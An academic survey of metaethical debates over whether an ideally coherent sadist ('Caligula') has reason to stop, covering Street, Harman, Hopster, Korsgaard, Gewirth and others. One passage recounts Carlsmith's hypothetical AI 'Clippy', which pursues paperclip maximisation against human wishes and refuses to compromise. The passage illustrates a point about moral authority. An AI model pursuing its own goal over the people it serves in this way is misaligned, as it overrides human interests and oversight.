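Levy mentions a familiar complaint that constructivism allows too many reasons, with Caligula as the usual example. In her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Street says that a theory of value must hold up in hypothetical cases and that ideally coherent eccentrics deserve far more attention than they have had. She argues that constructivism's verdict seems less strange once people look closely at what such a character would be like.

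One of Street's examples is an ideally coherent anorexic who values starving herself to death for the sake of a trim figure above anything else. Real people with anorexia are usually very different. One may misjudge how thin she is, and may want to finish her degree or see her sister's baby, so her family can truthfully say that starving herself is a mistake by her own standards. Street's character has no illusions and no deeper commitment that conflicts with her plan. Street suggests that, after long talks to make sure of this, we might say to her, "Go for it".

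An eccentric pictured in this way resembles a visitor from another planet more than a patient. Nobody expects such a visitor to have the same reasons as a human being, so the conclusion that the eccentric has reason to starve is much less surprising. People learn to judge who is making a mistake by dealing with human beings, who nearly always have other values to appeal to, and they easily expect the same of a character who by stipulation has none. If the reader has unknowingly imagined a woman with ordinary attachments, that woman would be mistaken to think she has reason to starve, as Street's theory also implies.

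The argument is harder to accept for Caligula, because nobody would encourage him to act on his reasons. Street can explain this without supposing that he is mistaken, since we care about his victims and so have reason to discourage him. One could separate the wish to stop him from the belief that he is mistaken by imagining him alone on an island for life, unable to hurt anybody but still convinced that he has reason to. Some people will think he is merely horrible, but others will still think he is mistaken, and their reaction cannot come from a wish to protect his victims, since he no longer has any.

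Levy also mentions the opposite complaint, that constructivism allows too few reasons. A man who could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything may not judge that he has any reason to do so. If he is an ordinary man in a bad mood, his other values probably give him one. But on this view, an ideally coherent man who cared nothing for strangers would have no reason to save the child. Even pictured accurately, he seems much less alien than Caligula, so Street's argument does less to make that conclusion easier to accept.

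### Does the theory need assumptions of its own?

Greif objects that the rules of valuing are too thin to determine what people have reason to do. He mainly disputes the rule that stronger values take priority. He tests whether a rule is constitutive of valuing by asking whether someone who breaks it is still valuing. Suppose Joe values his health more than smoking, but reasons from his wish to smoke to the conclusion that he need not live long. Joe may be irrational, but he is surely still valuing something, so the priority rule is not constitutive.

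Street then seems to have two unattractive options. She can keep the rule as a truth about how people ought to reason, but then the theory contains a norm that does not come from anyone's standpoint. Or she can drop it, in which case Joe's reasons depend on which value he considers first. Street accepts that if the order were arbitrary, there would be no fact about what his reasons are.

A Humean could answer that the strength of a value is already part of the standpoint. To value health more than smoking is, at least in part, to judge that health matters more when the two conflict. When Joe starts from smoking, he leaves out something he believes. In reply to a similar suggestion, Greif says that people rarely have views about the order in which to consider their values. But Joe only needs to care more about one thing than the other, as most people do.

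This answer does not cover every case. Greif also describes a closeted lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with several somewhat weaker concerns, including her religious beliefs and her fear of rejection. The concept of valuing does not settle whether several weaker values can together outweigh a strong one. Humeans may have to accept that some people's reasons are indeterminate, or else admit a substantive rule for weighing values. A single-minded Caligula has the same reasons on any sensible way of weighing values, but if he also had a dozen small scruples, his reasons might depend on which way was used.

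Greif raises a related problem. Suppose Alex knows that smoking threatens his projects, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He may be making a mistake by going against his values, or he may have just changed them and be making no mistake. Greif sees no way to tell these cases apart using the theory, but Street's remarks about depth suggest one. If Alex still pays into his pension and is still planning a book for his seventies, one outburst has not changed what he values. If he has given all that up, it is reasonable to say his values have changed.

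### Agents who contradict themselves

Levy's own objection concerns people who are much less coherent than Caligula. For example, a woman judges that she ought to have lunch at a café, where she can have either soup or salad, but not both. She judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and also that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. She fully accepts both judgements rather than wavering between them, and neither is deeper than the other.

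Neither counts as a genuine judgement under the rule against contradiction, so neither gives her a reason. She knows that the soup and the salad are both tasty and filling but has not judged that these facts are reasons to choose them. The theory then implies that she has no reason to have either. Levy finds this highly implausible, since she plainly has some reason to have each.

Given her judgement about lunch, she has a reason to take the necessary means to it. But neither dish is necessary, so she only has a reason to have one or the other. A new rule could give people reasons to take any sufficient means to their ends, and either dish would be sufficient for lunch. But killing herself would be sufficient to relieve her hunger, so the rule would also give her a reason to do that, even if one of her firmest convictions is that she has no such reason.

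Levy considers adding an exception for means that the agent judges she has no reason to take, but calls it ad hoc. There seems to be no principled basis for limiting the exception to sufficient means. If it also covered necessary means, the woman who must get to Rome could lose her reason to go there by judging, in ignorance, that she has no reason to board a plane.

A Humean might say that the woman needs only a reason to have one dish or the other, since she can order either and stop worrying. This is sensible advice, but it gives her no reason to have the soup itself. The Humean could add that hardly anyone is ever so confused, but Levy points out that Street cannot easily dismiss the case as imaginary when she insists on taking imaginary eccentrics seriously. Caligula never contradicts himself, so he does not raise this problem, and the theory therefore handles a perfectly consistent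 sadist more easily than it handles the confused woman.

### Relativism and disagreement

Street presents her theory as a new position in metaethics. Greif thinks it is a form of individual relativism, because it makes moral truths vary with each person's standpoint and treats any agreement between standpoints as accidental. On his reading, it makes no sense to ask whether torturing children for fun is wrong without specifying for whom. He adds that Street treats reasons for belief the same way. Whether someone ought to accept constructivism would then depend on their own standards for theories, so perhaps Greif should accept it while his reader should not.

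Street avoids one kind of relativism because, on her view, a person's reasons depend on that person's own standpoint, not the speaker's. If two prison guards disagree about what Caligula has reason to do, they are both talking about what follows from his standpoint, and at most one of them is right.

Some Humeans accept the label "relativist". Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends what he calls the "Humean or relativist" version of constructivism. The more serious worry is that relativists cannot explain how anyone disagrees with Caligula. If he says that torture is fine, meaning "fine by my values", and his critics say that it is not, meaning "not fine by ours", both claims can be true, just as a man in Bergen can truly say "It's raining here" while a woman in Madrid truly says "It isn't raining here".

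Barros argues that constructivism can deal with Caligula, especially if it adopts a theory of language called non-indexical contextualism. An indexical is a word like "here" or "I", which refers to different things when different people use it. If "wrong" worked like an indexical, Caligula and his critics would be making claims about different things. According to non-indexical contextualism, they make claims about the same thing, but the standard for whether a claim is true varies with the speaker's context.

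Suppose two sisters argue about whether their mother's fish soup is tasty. On the indexical view, each is describing her own palate, so they do not disagree. On the non-indexical view, one sister accepts the claim that the other rejects, although each may be right by her own palate. In the same way, Caligula accepts that torturing people for fun is fine and his critics reject that claim, so no one could consistently hold both opinions.

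This preserves a contradiction between what they say, but that may not be enough for them to disagree. Suppose "The bakery is open" expresses a single claim that is true at some times of day and false at others. A customer who accepts it at noon does not disagree with someone who rejects it at midnight. The dispute with Caligula differs because both sides want to settle what happens to the same victim, and they cannot both get their way.

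Even under non-indexical contextualism, Caligula's critics can be right by their standards while he is right by his. The view also does not create a disagreement about his reasons. His own standpoint determines them, so Street, Caligula and his victims should all agree that he has reason to torture.

### Looking back with regret

Greif's most troubling example is a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now deeply regrets having joined. When he joined, he was not misinformed, and he had no suppressed belief in equality that counted decisively against joining. On Street's theory, he had no conclusive reason at the time to stay out of the Klan, and he is wrong if he now thinks he did. Greif believes that such regret can be correct and that a theory of reasons should allow for it.

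The same would be true of a reformed Caligula. Suppose a fever changes his character, and he lies awake thinking about what he did to people. The theory implies that he did nothing he had conclusive reason not to do. A Humean can say that his horror is still appropriate, because his present values give him reason to feel it, just as a lorry driver who kills a cyclist through no fault of his own may regret it for the rest of his life. But the reformed Caligula, unlike the driver, thinks that he ought to have acted differently, and the Humean has to tell him that he is wrong about that.

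Greif also points out that a person's past mistakes can affect his present reasons. Through a series of mistakes in reasoning, a kind man might gradually drop his concern for other people and end up with Caligula's values, and his reasons would then be the result of those mistakes. If he were ideally coherent, he would know this, but he would have no reason to go back unless something in his new standpoint made it matter.

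### Shared history

Maclure thinks that Street's account of the practical standpoint is too individualistic. He compares values to money and soccer tournaments, which are real but exist only because of what people jointly believe and do. No single person can abolish their rules. He thinks that morality began with evolution and that people have since developed it together, often by resisting injustice. He gives the example of Canada's residential schools, which cut Indigenous children off from their families and languages. Few people now defend that policy, and he argues that this change followed decades of struggle by Indigenous peoples.

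Because people acquire their values within such a history, Maclure considers an ideally coherent Caligula conceivable but highly improbable. Something else, such as mental illness or a personality disorder, would have to explain how anyone came to be like that. Maclure adds that moral rules keep their authority when individuals break them, and that they provide *pro tanto* reasons to comply, which carry some weight but can be outweighed.

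This helps explain why Humeans can condemn cruelty so confidently and need not expect to meet many Caligulas. But the four claims concern possible agents, so the contradiction remains however improbable Caligula is. Maclure's point about authority could remove it if the shared rules give Caligula a reason to stop even though nothing in his own standpoint supports them. But Maclure would then have given up claim 2, and Caligula's reasons would no longer depend only on his own values. If the rules give him no such reason, the theory's verdict on him is the same as Street's. Maclure also concedes that his view offers no way to criticise a society consisting only of coherent Caligulas.

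### A contest of wills

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes what many people still find missing. He imagines Clippy, an AI system whose only goal, however well informed and reflective it became, would be to make as many paperclips as possible. Clippy and a human arrive at an empty planet. The human wants to fill it with happy people, Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips, and neither will share or bargain. If what is valuable depends on each agent's own values, their fight looks, from the outside, just like a fight between Clippy and a machine that makes staples, with each side only trying to impose its will on the other.

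Carlsmith contrasts this with how it feels to confront cruelty. Some men are kicking a homeless man in an alley for fun, and a passer-by tells them to stop. She speaks as if she has the authority to demand that they stop, and as if it comes from something beyond her own wishes. She is not reporting that she dislikes what they are doing, or warning them that they will regret it.

Showing that the men are mistaken would not explain this authority. Carlsmith uses a distinction between command and counsel that he recalls from Stephen Darwall's discussion of Hobbes. If a man is standing on your foot, you can counsel him that he would be happier if he got off, but you are also normally entitled to command him to get off. Carlsmith also imagines Bob, who is refusing a cancer treatment that he would want if he thought more clearly. Bob is making a serious mistake, but that does not obviously entitle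 other people to order him to have the treatment.

Carlsmith doubts that realism by itself gives anyone the authority to command Caligula. Suppose the one true goal were to maximise pleasure. Clippy would then be pursuing the wrong goal, but it would still be unclear why someone pursuing the right one was entitled to give Clippy orders. Realists can more easily say that Caligula is wrong, but like Humeans they still have to explain what entitles anyone to command him.

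The answer Carlsmith finds most promising for Humeans appeals to cooperation. Agents with very different goals have strong reason to commit to rules that let each pursue its goals without constant fighting. When the passer-by in the alley says "Stop", she speaks for such rules and treats the men as members of a community that lives by them, not as wild animals. Even Clippy might do better by accepting half the planet than by risking a war for all of it. Its fight with the human looks like a pure contest of wills partly because Carlsmith stipulates that neither will compromise, a stipulation he says is important.

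Carlsmith admits that the appeal to cooperation does not fully capture his reaction to the men in the alley. Its force also depends on how much Caligula needs other people. If he needs tradesmen, doctors and allies, he has reason to accept rules that protect them, and perhaps rules that protect everybody. Carlsmith suggests that the agents might choose the rules without knowing who will be strong or weak, but on Street's theory Caligula has reason to honour that choice only if something in his own standpoint supports doing so. An emperor with a loyal army who needs no one's goodwill may have no such reason, and the Humean can then appeal only to other people's reasons to stop him.

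## The view that Caligula is not a moral agent

Street counts Caligula as a moral agent and gives up the idea that all moral agents are required not to torture people for fun. Hopster starts from her theory of reasons but thinks it can give moral judgements more authority than she claims for them. He suggests that a coherent Caligula is not a moral agent, and so would not be a counterexample to a requirement on all moral agents.

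### Objectivity as standpoint-invariance

Most people think that "cruelty is wrong" has more authority than "liver is disgusting". Realists explain the difference by saying that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Antirealists cannot say this, so Hopster offers them a substitute, standpoint-invariance, on which a moral judgement is more objective the more diverse the standpoints it follows from. A fully objective judgement would follow from the standpoint of every moral agent, however much they differed in other ways.

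A judgement can be invariant across standpoints without being independent of them. If it followed from every standpoint, its truth would still depend on those standpoints, just as a joke that made everybody laugh, in every country and every century, would still be funny only because of how people respond to it.

Standpoints agree to some extent because human beings share most of their evolutionary history and therefore many of their needs. Hopster thinks everyone may agree, for example, that a fire is a reason not to put your hand in it. But people who make moral judgements usually think that a person has reason to comply with those judgements even if complying serves none of that person's desires or interests, which is a stronger claim than agreement.

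To account for this, Hopster relies on the fact that people can be wrong about their own standpoints. He extends his example of Laura and the bluefin tuna by adding Louis, who wants to preserve the species and holds that no human being has reason to order it. Laura disagrees. Louis cares whether his judgement actually follows from her standpoint. If it does, she has a reason not to order the tuna, even if she thinks it doesn't. Louis may be wrong about her standpoint because he cannot see everything she values, but her friends know a good deal about her values, and even strangers share much of her background.

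Louis also wants to change Laura's mind, perhaps by telling her about fish stocks. Hopster thinks this wish is typical of moral judgement. People seldom have the same wish about matters of taste, such as a love of pistachio ice cream.

On this account, objectivity comes in degrees. A rule about fasting that follows only from the standpoints of the monks in one monastery is barely objective, while a rule against killing one's neighbours may follow from nearly everyone's standpoint. Objectivity depends on how diverse the standpoints are, not how many there are, so adding a thousand monks would make the fasting rule very little more objective. Hopster gives no way of measuring diversity. He considers it an advantage that the account allows for degrees, because survey experiments suggest that people treat some moral judgements as more objective than others. In his dissertation, *Moral Objectivity*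 (2019), Hopster still defends a moderate antirealist account of this kind, under the name "stance-invariance".

### From invariance to exclusion

Hopster's argument for excluding eccentrics like Caligula has roughly these steps:

1. A judgement about an agent's reasons is correct if and only if it follows from that agent's standpoint.
2. A moral judgement is fully objective only if it follows from the standpoint of every moral agent.
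3. Even if a great many people regard a moral judgement as fully objective, there could be a fully coherent agent from whose standpoint it does not follow.
4. In the most extreme cases of this kind, it is most sensible to conclude that the agent is not a moral agent.
5. Such an agent therefore does not prevent the judgement from being fully objective.

The fifth step is not explicit in the paper, but it explains what the exclusion is for. If every imaginable dissenter counted as a moral agent, steps 2 and 3 would imply that hardly any moral judgement could be fully objective.

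The fourth step does not follow from the first three. Street accepts the theory of reasons behind the argument and still treats Caligula as a moral agent. Hopster presents the exclusion as the sensible conclusion without giving an account of moral agency that would support it. A constructivist could supply one by requiring moral agents to be able to reason their way to moral requirements, which Caligula cannot do. Without such an account, the exclusion may look ad hoc.

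Step 4 also covers only the most extreme cases, which is not enough for full objectivity. A hypothetical woman, Marta, might be fully coherent and kind to almost everyone, but see nothing wrong with torturing a burglar for fun. She is much less bizarre than Caligula, and many ordinary people have enjoyed watching public floggings. If she is a moral agent, and the judgement that nobody should torture people for fun does not follow from her standpoint, then that judgement is not fully objective.

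Hopster could reply that the requirement is still highly objective. But claim 1, that the requirement binds every moral agent, is either true or false. To keep claim 1, he would have to exclude Marta from moral agency too, and every other coherent person who rejects the requirement.

### The supporting points

Hopster returns to the exclusion in answering the objection that Humean constructivism is too relativist because it implies that Caligula makes no mistake. He gives the constructivist two possible replies.

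One response to the objection is that intuitions about Caligula are very weak evidence, because he is radically different from anyone people have met. Hopster suggests that we should perhaps suspend our intuitions about what Caligula has most reason to do. This would weaken the objection, but it would also weaken the case for excluding him from moral agency, because someone who cannot trust the intuition that Caligula is mistaken has no better reason to trust the intuition that he is not a moral agent.

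The other reply is that ordinary opinion does matter but may favour the constructivist. Hopster cites experiments in which people applied their moral judgements less strictly the more foreign the agents were, with aliens as the extreme case. He infers that people may not regard a creature like Caligula as a moral agent. This inference depends on how much Caligula resembles an alien, and Hopster notes that nobody had yet tested cases involving ideally coherent eccentrics.

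Hopster argues that the resemblance is close because ideal coherence is rare, and even the historical Caligula probably lacked it. He also cites Street's comparison with a visitor from another planet, and suggests that a coherent torturer might come from a distant possible world and share neither our evolutionary history nor our social practices.

He adds that Caligula may not share our factual knowledge, but the example stipulates that Caligula knows the facts that matter. If Caligula is strange, it must be because of his values or the history that produced them.

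Being unfamiliar or rare does not settle whether Caligula is a moral agent. Suppose a creature with no human ancestors landed in a field, apologised to the farmer for flattening his barley and promised to pay for it. Most people would treat the creature as a moral agent, and the farmer could rightly be annoyed if it left without paying. If Caligula is not a moral agent, this must be because of how he responds to other people's suffering.

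### Can an excluded agent be correct?

In the conclusion of the same paper, Hopster says that eccentrics who are "correct in their eccentric moral judgements" are possible, at least in theory. He calls moral conflict potentially tragic, because there may be no ultimate ground for deciding which side is right. But if Caligula is not a moral agent, it is unclear how he could be right in a moral conflict, or even take part in one.

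One way to reconcile the two statements is to distinguish between judging correctly and being subject to a requirement. A man who judges that he has no reason to pay a tennis club's subscription can be right because he is not a member. Caligula could be right in the same way that morality gives him no reason to stop. But the man and the club are not in a tragic conflict about the subscription, so this does not explain what Hopster says about moral conflict.

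Alternatively, the exclusion could describe how people ordinarily think, while the conclusion states what the theory implies. Hopster's answer to the relativity objection fits this reading, because there he presents the exclusion as a possible feature of ordinary thinking. Earlier in the paper, however, he recommends the exclusion as the conclusion a constructivist should draw.

The statements fit together best if they are about different agents. Hopster denies moral agency only to the most extreme eccentrics, so others could have coherent but abhorrent values and still be moral agents. His reply to the reformed Klan member example supports this reading. If the man's earlier values gave him no ground for rejecting racism, even with full information and imagination, Hopster suggests that the later self may be confused in criticising the earlier one, but he does not suggest that the earlier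 self lacked moral agency.

This reading makes the paper consistent, but some of the remaining eccentrics would then be moral agents who correctly reject requirements that almost everyone else accepts, so those requirements would not bind every moral agent. Caligula would no longer be a counterexample to claim 1, but Marta still would be. Hopster also gives no test for when an eccentric is extreme enough to exclude.

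### Harman's inner judgements

Gilbert Harman defended a narrower restriction on moral criticism in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), which appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). He argued that morality arises from tacit agreements between people, and that certain moral judgements make sense only in relation to such an agreement. He compared them to judgements of size, since a dog may be large for a chihuahua but not for dogs in general.

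Harman calls these judgements inner judgements. A speaker makes one by saying that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. Calling a man evil or an institution unjust is not an inner judgement. According to Harman, an inner judgement implies that the agent has reasons to act, and that the speaker endorses those reasons. We therefore make inner judgements only about people who we think could be motivated by the relevant moral considerations.

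His first example involves intelligent beings from outer space who do not care about human life or happiness. They have no reason to avoid an action just because it would injure us. Harman finds it odd to say that they ought not to attack us. We would resist them, and might even destroy them, but we would think of them as terrible enemies, not as beings who were failing to do what they ought. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman describes using a case about Martians in class discussions to tell whether someone is intuitively a relativist.

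Another example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect members of the "family" and despise everyone else. He is assigned to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt, and would only laugh if we tried to persuade him that he ought not to. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, though we can call him a criminal and send the police after him.

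This claim does not apply to every use of "ought". Detectives waiting at the bank can say that the killer ought to arrive soon, meaning that they expect him. They can say that he ought to use the back door, meaning that it would be the rational way in. They can also say that gangsters ought not to go around killing people, meaning that it is terrible that they do. Harman accepts all three uses. He also accepts that the killing is wrong, and objects only to saying that it is wrong of the killer to do it.

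Harman also thinks it sounds too weak to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews. He concludes that the judgement sounds odd because Hitler seems to have been beyond the reach of the moral considerations behind it, not because the crime was so enormous. Stalin also ordered mass killings, but someone with a favourable view of him might imagine that he did so in anguish, because he thought the alternative would be even worse. It sounds much less odd to say that a man like that ought not to have done it.

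The example shows less than Harman needs, because a remark can be too weak and still be true. If a man has drunk a whole bottle of whisky, the remark that he has had a drink is too weak, but it is true.

Harman thinks inner judgements become less appropriate as people's principles become more remote from ours. He compares two societies that practise slavery. In one, the slave-owners' own principles count against slavery, but they don't see this because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. We can say that they ought to free their slaves, because we are appealing to principles they share with us. In the other society, nothing in the accepted principles counts against slavery. We can still call that society unjust, but Harman thinks it would be inappropriate to say it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves.

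### Exempt from one demand or from all

Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, holds that a moral demand applies to someone only if he accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of nonmoral facts, a failure to think something through, or a nonmoral mental defect such as confusion or mental illness. Caligula does not accept the demand not to torture, and he is neither ignorant nor confused. Unless he has some other nonmoral defect, the demand does not apply to him.

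Harman is inclined to believe that some professional criminals are in this position with regard to killing. They have no qualms about it, and he thinks they need not be misinformed, irrational or ill. But they are still subject to some moral demands.

One might object that there must be a reason why the demand not to kill applies to a bank clerk but not to a hit man, and that this reason would seem to be a deeper moral principle that applies to both. Harman replies that the explanation need not be a moral principle. The clerk and the hit man start with different commitments, so it may be rational for the clerk to accept the demand but not for the hit man. The only demand that applies to both might then be the demand to be rational.

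Harman's position differs from Hopster's because Harman does not deny that the criminals are moral agents. He denies that the demand not to kill binds them. Someone who applied his view to Caligula would give up claim 1, as Street does, and would not need to give up claim 4.

The difference matters if Caligula keeps his promises because he thinks he owes it to people. On Humean constructivism, the requirement to keep promises then binds him, because it follows from his own standpoint. But if he is not a moral agent, no moral requirement binds him, including that one. Hopster's exclusion is therefore too broad if Caligula's standpoint supports any moral requirements. Harman, by contrast, can say that the demand to keep promises applies to Caligula but the demand not to torture does not.

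### Pointless or senseless criticism

Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, agrees that it is odd to tell the killer that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but explains the oddness differently. It would be senseless to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian. Lomasky says the same about a man who strokes a frightened child's hair in a park, if brain damage prevents him from understanding or responding to the father's complaint.

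The killer differs from Caligula because he can understand moral criticism and respond to some judgements about what he ought to do. If someone told him that we all have our jobs to do and that he ought to get on with killing Ortcutt, he would probably agree. Lomasky argues that if this statement makes sense, its denial should too. This argument is not decisive, because the killer may take "ought" to refer to what is rational or to what he owes the "family", and Harman can allow judgements of both kinds.

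Lomasky's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose you are talking to a Kantian who is horrified by murder but believes people should keep their promises, and who knows that the killer has contracted to kill Ortcutt. If he respects your moral opinions, there is a point in telling him that the killer ought not to do it. The remark makes sense even though the killer would sneer at it. Lomasky concludes that saying the same thing to the killer also makes sense, but is pointless because it has no chance of influencing him.

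Arguing with Caligula would be pointless, but on Lomasky's account the requirement not to torture could still apply to him. This does not show that the requirement does apply, because a statement can make sense and still be false. Humeans can say that "Caligula ought to stop" is false because he has no reason to stop.

The dispute is then about where reasons come from rather than which sentences sound odd. Harman assumes that an agent's reasons must come from his goals, desires or intentions. He acknowledges that Kantians disagree and leaves a full discussion for another occasion.

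### Moral feeling and the sense of justice

Kant believed that reason itself could move people to act, but he also described a person who could not be aware of any obligation. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he discusses moral feeling, the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure at the thought that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. He argues that people can have a duty to cultivate this feeling but not to acquire it, because they need it to be aware of any obligation at all. He says that no human being entirely lacks moral feeling, and that anyone who did would be "morally dead".

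Kant's account of moral death gives limited support to excluding Caligula, because Kant thinks no one is morally dead. A coherent Caligula might also still feel uneasy when aware of doing wrong, in which case he would not be morally dead in Kant's sense.

John Rawls made a similar remark in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) about people who lack a sense of justice, by which he meant an effective desire to act on principles of justice. He argued that someone who acted justly only out of self-interest would have no ties of friendship or trust and could not feel resentment or indignation. He concluded that such a person would lack some of the attitudes and capacities we include in the notion of humanity.

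According to Rawls, a person without a sense of justice would also lack friendship, trust and the capacity for resentment, so we can ask whether Caligula lacks these too. He might have friends whom he trusts. If a general betrayed him, he might resent it as an injustice, or he might replace the general as he would a lame horse. If he felt resentment, he would not fit Rawls's description, however cruel he was to strangers.

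### What each view withholds

| Who | The person they have in mind | What they withhold | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopster | A fully coherent agent with very bizarre judgements | Moral agency | Reasons that follow from his own standpoint |
| Harman | Someone whom the relevant moral considerations cannot motivate | Inner judgements based on those considerations | Other moral criticism, and perhaps other moral demands |
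| Kant | A human being with no moral feeling | Moral agency, since he could not be aware of any duty | The ability to act on impulse |
| Rawls | Someone with no sense of justice | Part of what we mean by humanity | The ability to pursue his own interests |

None of these philosophers denies that the person is an agent in the ordinary sense. The killer can plan a murder, and a morally dead man could still look for food. They disagree more about which kinds of criticism are still appropriate. Harman can call Caligula evil, because that is not an inner judgement. It is less clear whether Hopster can, since people do not usually call a crocodile evil, even one that has killed a person.

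Even if Caligula is not a moral agent or inner judgements do not apply to him, there may still be limits on how other people may treat him. Harman says that people who do not accept the moral agreement are outside it, and in extreme cases are outlaws or enemies, but that the agreement may still limit what its members can do to them. Rawls holds that the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good is enough to entitle someone to equal justice, and he leaves open whether it is necessary. Caligula could also still be a moral patient.

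## The view that a coherent Caligula is impossible

Hopster and Harman both accept that a man can be coherent and well informed and still have no reason to spare his victims, so they have to limit either which agents morality binds or which criticisms make sense. Neither limit would be necessary if claim 3 were false and a fully coherent Caligula were impossible.

Kantians usually defend this view by deriving morality from agency. Another argument, based on how we interpret agents, is that some values are so strange that we could never have good grounds for attributing them to anyone.

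### Korsgaard's argument

The best-known derivation comes from Christine Korsgaard's Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*. Korsgaard begins with the fact that people can think about their own desires. A dog that wants a sausage simply goes for it, but a woman who wants one can notice the desire and ask whether to act on it. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human being can step back from any desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
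2. While she reflects, she cannot act without an answer, and a desire gives her a reason only if she endorses it on reflection.
3. To endorse some desires and reject others, she needs a principle. It must be one she gives herself, since she could question any principle that came from outside.
4. Her principles express her practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as "mother", "Catholic" or "psychiatrist".
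5. She could give up most of these identities, but not her need to have some identity or other. She has that need because she is human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective animal that needs reasons to act.
6. Her particular identities can matter to her only if she treats that need as important. If she values anything, she must therefore value her own humanity.
7. Reasons are public, so if her own humanity gives people reasons, other people's humanity gives her reasons too.
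8. She must therefore value humanity in everyone, and cannot coherently judge that she has most reason to torture someone for fun.

Caligula can accept the first four steps. Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative, which requires us to act only on principles we could will as laws, from the moral law, which requires us to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. She thinks the argument about free choice establishes only the categorical imperative, because it leaves open whom the law must take into account. At step 4, she says, moral obligation is "not yet on the table". Someone might make it his law to follow the desire of the moment, or to serve his own interests over a lifetime.

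Caligula might think of himself as a connoisseur of suffering. He would despise a clumsy flogging, and he might wonder how he could live with himself if he once spared a senator out of pity. In a commentary on Korsgaard's lectures, G. A. Cohen made a similar point about a Mafioso whose identity obliges him to do hideous things. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's code does give him obligations, but that he would give it up if he kept reflecting until no question remained. An ideally coherent Caligula has already finished reflecting, so this reply works against him only if the later steps of her argument are sound.

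Step 6 is open to doubt because Caligula's need for an identity may explain why anything matters to him without being something he values. Thirst, for example, makes water valuable to a man even if he doesn't value being thirsty. Street adds that someone who sets aside all her values to ask whether to value anything has no standard left by which to answer.

### From one's own humanity to other people's

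Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, questions whether consistency requires Caligula to value anyone else's humanity if he values his own. He would contradict himself if he also judged his own humanity worthless, but not if he were indifferent to his victim's. Similarly, a woman can treasure her father's watch without being committed to treasuring every father's watch.

Caligula can even treat like cases alike by turning his attitude into a rule that each person has reason to value his or her own humanity. His victim then has reason to escape, but he has no reason to let her go.

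Korsgaard accepts part of this. In a passage Samuel (2022) quotes in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, she says that if reasons were essentially private, consistency would not force her to take anyone else's into account. Her argument therefore depends heavily on step 7. She models that step on Wittgenstein's claim that nobody could have a language only he could understand. She thinks a reason only one person could grasp is equally impossible, so reasons must be things people can share.

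But people can understand a reason without having it themselves. A chess player sees why her opponent wants to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to hand it over. In Korsgaard's example, someone torments a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Korsgaard thinks the tormentor can carry on, but not just as before, because he has heard the words as a reason to stop. Caligula understands the words too, and he picked a human victim partly because she would know what was happening to her. But he can understand them without having a reason to stop.

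Even if understanding his victim's plea meant giving it some weight, Caligula might give more weight to his own amusement. Korsgaard needs the stronger conclusion that the plea defeats his reason to torture her.

Samuel raises a different objection, which would stand even if the derivation worked. If Samuel promises himself to smile at strangers more often and then scowls at one, he has broken a promise that was about the stranger but made to himself. Samuel suspects that Korsgaard turns duties to other people into duties of this kind, because their authority over an agent ultimately comes from the agent's authority over himself. Caligula would then owe it to himself to spare his victim, whereas most people think he owes it to her.

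### Gewirth on what every agent needs

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to show that agents have duties to other people without claiming that reasons are public. His principle of generic consistency requires each agent to respect the generic rights of the people he affects as well as his own. These are rights to freedom and well-being, which anyone needs in order to act for any purpose, even suicide.

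In Caligula's case, the argument begins with a purpose he regards as good, torturing a prisoner. He needs freedom and basic well-being to pursue it, so he must regard them as necessary. According to Gewirth, he must then claim a right to them, since otherwise he would have to accept that other people may take them away. His only ground for the claim is that he is an agent with purposes. The prisoner is one too, so Caligula must grant him the same right or contradict himself.

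Caligula can reject the step in Gewirth's argument that has him claim a right. He must want other people not to interfere with him, and he may post guards to make sure they don't, but he doesn't have to think that they would wrong him by interfering. Similarly, if two shipwrecked sailors both need the only lifebelt, each can fight for it without thinking that the other is obliged to let go. Bernard Williams made a similar objection to Gewirth.

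A defender of Gewirth could say that the right is only prudential at first, meaning that Caligula claims it from his own point of view and for his own purposes. But that claim generalizes only to the claim that every agent has prudential grounds to resist interference. Caligula can accept that the prisoner has such grounds and still keep him in chains.

### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith's "A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons" (2013) begins with what makes a good agent. Agents have the capacities to learn about the world and to satisfy their desires, and an ideal agent would exercise both as well as possible. These capacities can conflict. For example, a shopkeeper who badly wants to believe his business is sound could satisfy that desire by not opening his bank statements. Smith argues that an ideal agent would avoid such conflicts by also wanting not to interfere with its own use of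 these capacities.

An agent also depends on its later self, so it should want to protect that self's capacities. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary to leave out other agents. An ideal agent would therefore want to help everyone exercise these capacities and would not want to interfere with anyone.

Caligula can deny that it is arbitrary to stop at his later self. His later self, unlike his victims, will remember his plans and carry them out. Smith needs to explain why this difference should not count, and he cannot do so by appealing to consistency alone.

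It is also unclear which of the four claims Smith's theory would refute. If coherence itself requires the desire not to interfere, Caligula is impossible and claim 3 is false. But if the desire belongs to a separate ideal of agency, Caligula may be fully coherent and merely a poor agent. Smith could still say that Caligula has reason to be a better agent, but that reason would not come from Caligula's own standpoint, so Smith would give up claim 2.

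### Universal content for Humeans

Dale Dorsey looks for universal content within Humean constructivism in "A Perfectionist Humean Constructivism" (2016). If every possible standpoint shared some values, a Humean could hold that some reasons are universal and still say that all reasons come from standpoints. Street's rules of valuing do not provide such values, since they concern means, ends and contradictions.

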